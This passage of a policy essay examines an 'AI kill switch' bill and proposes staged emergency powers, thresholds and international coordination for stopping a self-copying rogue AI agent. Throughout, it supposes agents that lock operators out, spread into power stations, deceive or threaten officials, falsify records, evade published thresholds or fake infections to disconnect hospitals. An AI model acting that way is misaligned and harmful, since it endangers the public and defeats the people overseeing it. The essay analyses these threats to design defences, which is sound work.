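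The bill may not cover either of the summer's emergencies, although the announcement says it addresses both. The June order concerned users who might get around a model's safeguards, which does not obviously fit any of the four triggers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, and the bill excludes structured testing. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The bill would be clearer if it said that the exclusion ends as soon as an agent acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

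Among other objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says he thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill to resolve a cyber intrusion immediately. That is a fair point about agents that act within minutes, but a model may run an attack for days, as OpenAI's did, and an order on the second day can still prevent a lot of harm.

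Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. This could happen, though companies need that minimum anyway. His objection that American law does not govern Chinese systems is harder to answer. It matters most for open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which anyone can run without help from the Chinese developer.

His most serious worry is abuse. Officials who can shut down a technology that people use to find and share information could use that power to control speech, and Congress dropped a proposal for an internet kill switch in 2010 partly for that reason. The June order makes this worry more credible, but it also shows that the government can shut models down without the bill. The bill would at least add a list of triggers, a report to Congress and an explicit right to go to court. It would be a better safeguard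 if it also barred officials from using export letters to shut models down, set a time limit and required independent evidence.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. It opens by imagining an AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers. The bill would be of limited use in that scenario, because an order to a company that has lost control of its servers achieves nothing until someone cuts their power or network connection. But this is a reason to require an off switch that the model can't reach. A kill switch could also cause a disaster if an intruder used it to stop a model that hospitals relied on, so the switch needs at least as much protection as the model.

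### Deciding before the facts are clear

In its 2025 study of preparedness, RAND found that governments and companies have no common framework for loss-of-control incidents and no clear thresholds for an emergency response. They also disagree about which warning signs matter. Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own tests, which outsiders rarely check. RAND recommends a shared definition with criteria for detecting incidents, and wants governments to consider mandatory reporting and protection for employees who report concerns. Developers should write down who must be told about a problem at each stage and practise the procedure regularly.

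A written threshold helps because people under pressure tend to wait for one more piece of evidence. But a threshold based only on harm already done can mislead, because an agent that has killed nobody but is quietly copying itself into power stations may be far more dangerous than one that has caused $100 million in damage. Thresholds should therefore also include what an agent can do and how fast it is spreading.

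Smith and colleagues ran four exercises that show how hard it is to choose a response without knowing who is behind an attack. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought a rogue AI might have spread too far for any response to be effective. The players gave priority to fast technical analysis, as well as to planning and backup systems.

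These simulations used an extreme scenario, so they provide little evidence of how likely such an attack is. But the players' difficulty would also arise in a smaller outbreak, which suggests that responders should start with steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as quarantine.

Colgan and colleagues add that a capable agent could interfere with the decision by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by falsifying the records they rely on. Decision-makers should therefore have at least one source of evidence that the agent can't alter, such as traffic measurements from a separate company, and a way to confirm orders in person.

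### Powers agreed in advance

Countries could divide the powers according to how much harm each measure does and how easy it is to reverse. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review of dangerous models, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. The arrangement below applies the same time limits to an outbreak.

| Measure | Who may order it | What they must show | Limit |
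|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine hosts, suspend accounts or rented machines | Providers, immediately | Specific evidence about each host or account | 72 hours, unless the cyber agency renews it |
| Slow or stop a model | The developer, or the cyber agency if the developer refuses | Evidence that the model is driving the agent | 30 days, with court review |
| Delete copies from owners' machines | A judge, at the agency's request | Milder measures are not enough, and the removal has passed a test | One removal program and a defined group of hosts |
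| Close cloud regions or cut national connections | The head of government and another senior minister | A danger of mass death or lasting loss of control, and good reason to think the measure will work | A few days, unless parliament extends it |

Letting providers act without waiting for permission can greatly reduce the number of copies left to deal with. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days and providers can quarantine 30% of them each day. If providers start at once, 10,000 active copies fall to about 2,500 in 11 days. If they must wait three days for permission, there are 20,000 copies when they start and about 7,300 on the eleventh day, nearly three times as many as without the delay.

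Acting first also disconnects some people by mistake. If 92% of alarms are correct, quarantining 10,000 affected hosts also disconnects about 870 unaffected owners. If three days offline costs each of them $100, they lose $87,000 in total. If only 9% of alarms are correct, about 101,000 unaffected owners lose $10.1 million. Providers therefore need an agreed standard of evidence, a telephone line for people who object, and a list of customers with medical equipment. They should also face penalties for using this power for anything else, such as cutting off a customer in a billing dispute.

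Quarantine greatly reduces the harm caused by delay, so the judge can take several days to decide carefully. The judge should have to consider the harm to owners, which an American search warrant doesn't require. In the hypothetical case, a judge might approve deletion on the 9,950 ordinary machines after a successful trial with volunteers, but require a hospital's own staff to agree before deletion on each of the other 50.

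This reasoning fails if a quarantined copy controls equipment that could endanger people, such as a hospital ward's monitors or a factory's machinery, because somebody then has to act before a judge can. The fairest exception would let the agency delete a copy when life is in immediate danger and no one at the site can stop the copy. The agency would have to justify the deletion to a judge within a day. The exception should not cover threats to money or data, because almost any outbreak threatens those.

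Only political leaders should order a shutdown that could interrupt food, power or medical care for millions of people. Technical experts can estimate what a shutdown would do, but they have no special authority to decide whose lives to put at risk. Leaders also have conflicts of interest, as the many internet shutdowns during elections and protests show. A short time limit and a vote in parliament would make abuse harder, though parliament would need a way to meet without the disconnected network.

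An agent could read any published plan and stay just below its thresholds. To make this harder, governments can publish who may act and what limits apply but keep secret the technical signs that providers look for. An agent that behaved cautiously to avoid quarantine would also spread more slowly, which would help responders.

An outside body should review the response soon afterwards. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend how to prevent more. The board could not impose rules or establish liability, which might encourage witnesses to speak openly. But it would be part of CISA, so it would be poorly placed to examine CISA's mistakes. A separate body should do that, and should be able to order payment from a fund set up before the emergency.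 Computer owners could then claim small losses without proving that anyone was careless.

### When software may decide

Some decisions are needed faster than people can make them. OpenAI's goal of automatic shutdown for severe problems is easy to defend because it applies to the company's own servers, and the company would bear most of the harm from a false alarm.

Suppose a developer gets 100 severe alerts a year, of which one is real, and each needless pause costs $50,000. Pausing automatically then costs about $5 million a year. If a human check would take an hour, automatic pausing is worthwhile if an extra hour of the real incident would do more than about $5 million of harm, which an agent loose in another company's systems could easily do.

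Automatic quarantine of customers needs more care, since the provider's mistakes harm other people. An agent could also imitate the signs of infection on a hospital's network to get the hospital disconnected. A limit on automatic actions would contain both problems. For example, a provider's software might quarantine up to 1,000 homes an hour before a person had to approve more. At that rate, even one provider could handle the roughly 2,600 new copies a day in the hypothetical outbreak, but a faulty rule could not disconnect a whole city before somebody noticed.

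Software should not delete files from strangers' machines or shut down a cloud region without a person's approval. A person would probably make mistakes too, but would be more likely to notice, for example, that one of the hosts belongs to a dialysis clinic, and could be asked to explain the decision afterwards.

### When states disagree

Countries may disagree about whether to stop a model. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that the American order in June cut Britain off from Anthropic's models without warning. Britain has export powers that could cover AI, but in September its government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). A country without such a power depends on the decisions of the country where the model runs.

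Rasser proposes that allies recognise one another's security evaluations, starting with an existing network of ten governments that work on measuring AI. This could make shutdowns more predictable, because a foreign government would see the evidence and know the rules beforehand, but it would not give that government a veto. If the United States believed that a model was driving an outbreak, it would be very unlikely to leave the model running just because an ally's businesses used it. The ally could reasonably expect the United States to warn its hospitals and give them time to move to another model, unless the outbreak had to be stopped within minutes.

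States may also disagree about cleaning up hosts. Suppose every country except one stops all the copies on its territory, and the last does nothing about its 500 hosts. If the copies doubled every three days, there would be 10,000 again in about 13 days, many of them on machines abroad. The other countries would have good reason to press that country to act, but international law limits what they may do on machines there without its consent.

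Other governments can do more on their own networks, where internet providers can filter traffic from the 500 hosts and computer owners can repair the weaknesses that the agent uses. They can also send the reluctant government a list of the hosts and offer to help. In the campaign against PlugX, far more countries asked for data on their infected networks than went through with removal. An international body that collected and verified such data would therefore be useful even if it could not give orders. Governments that would never let a foreign agency into their citizens' computers may still be willing to act on a list they can check themselves.
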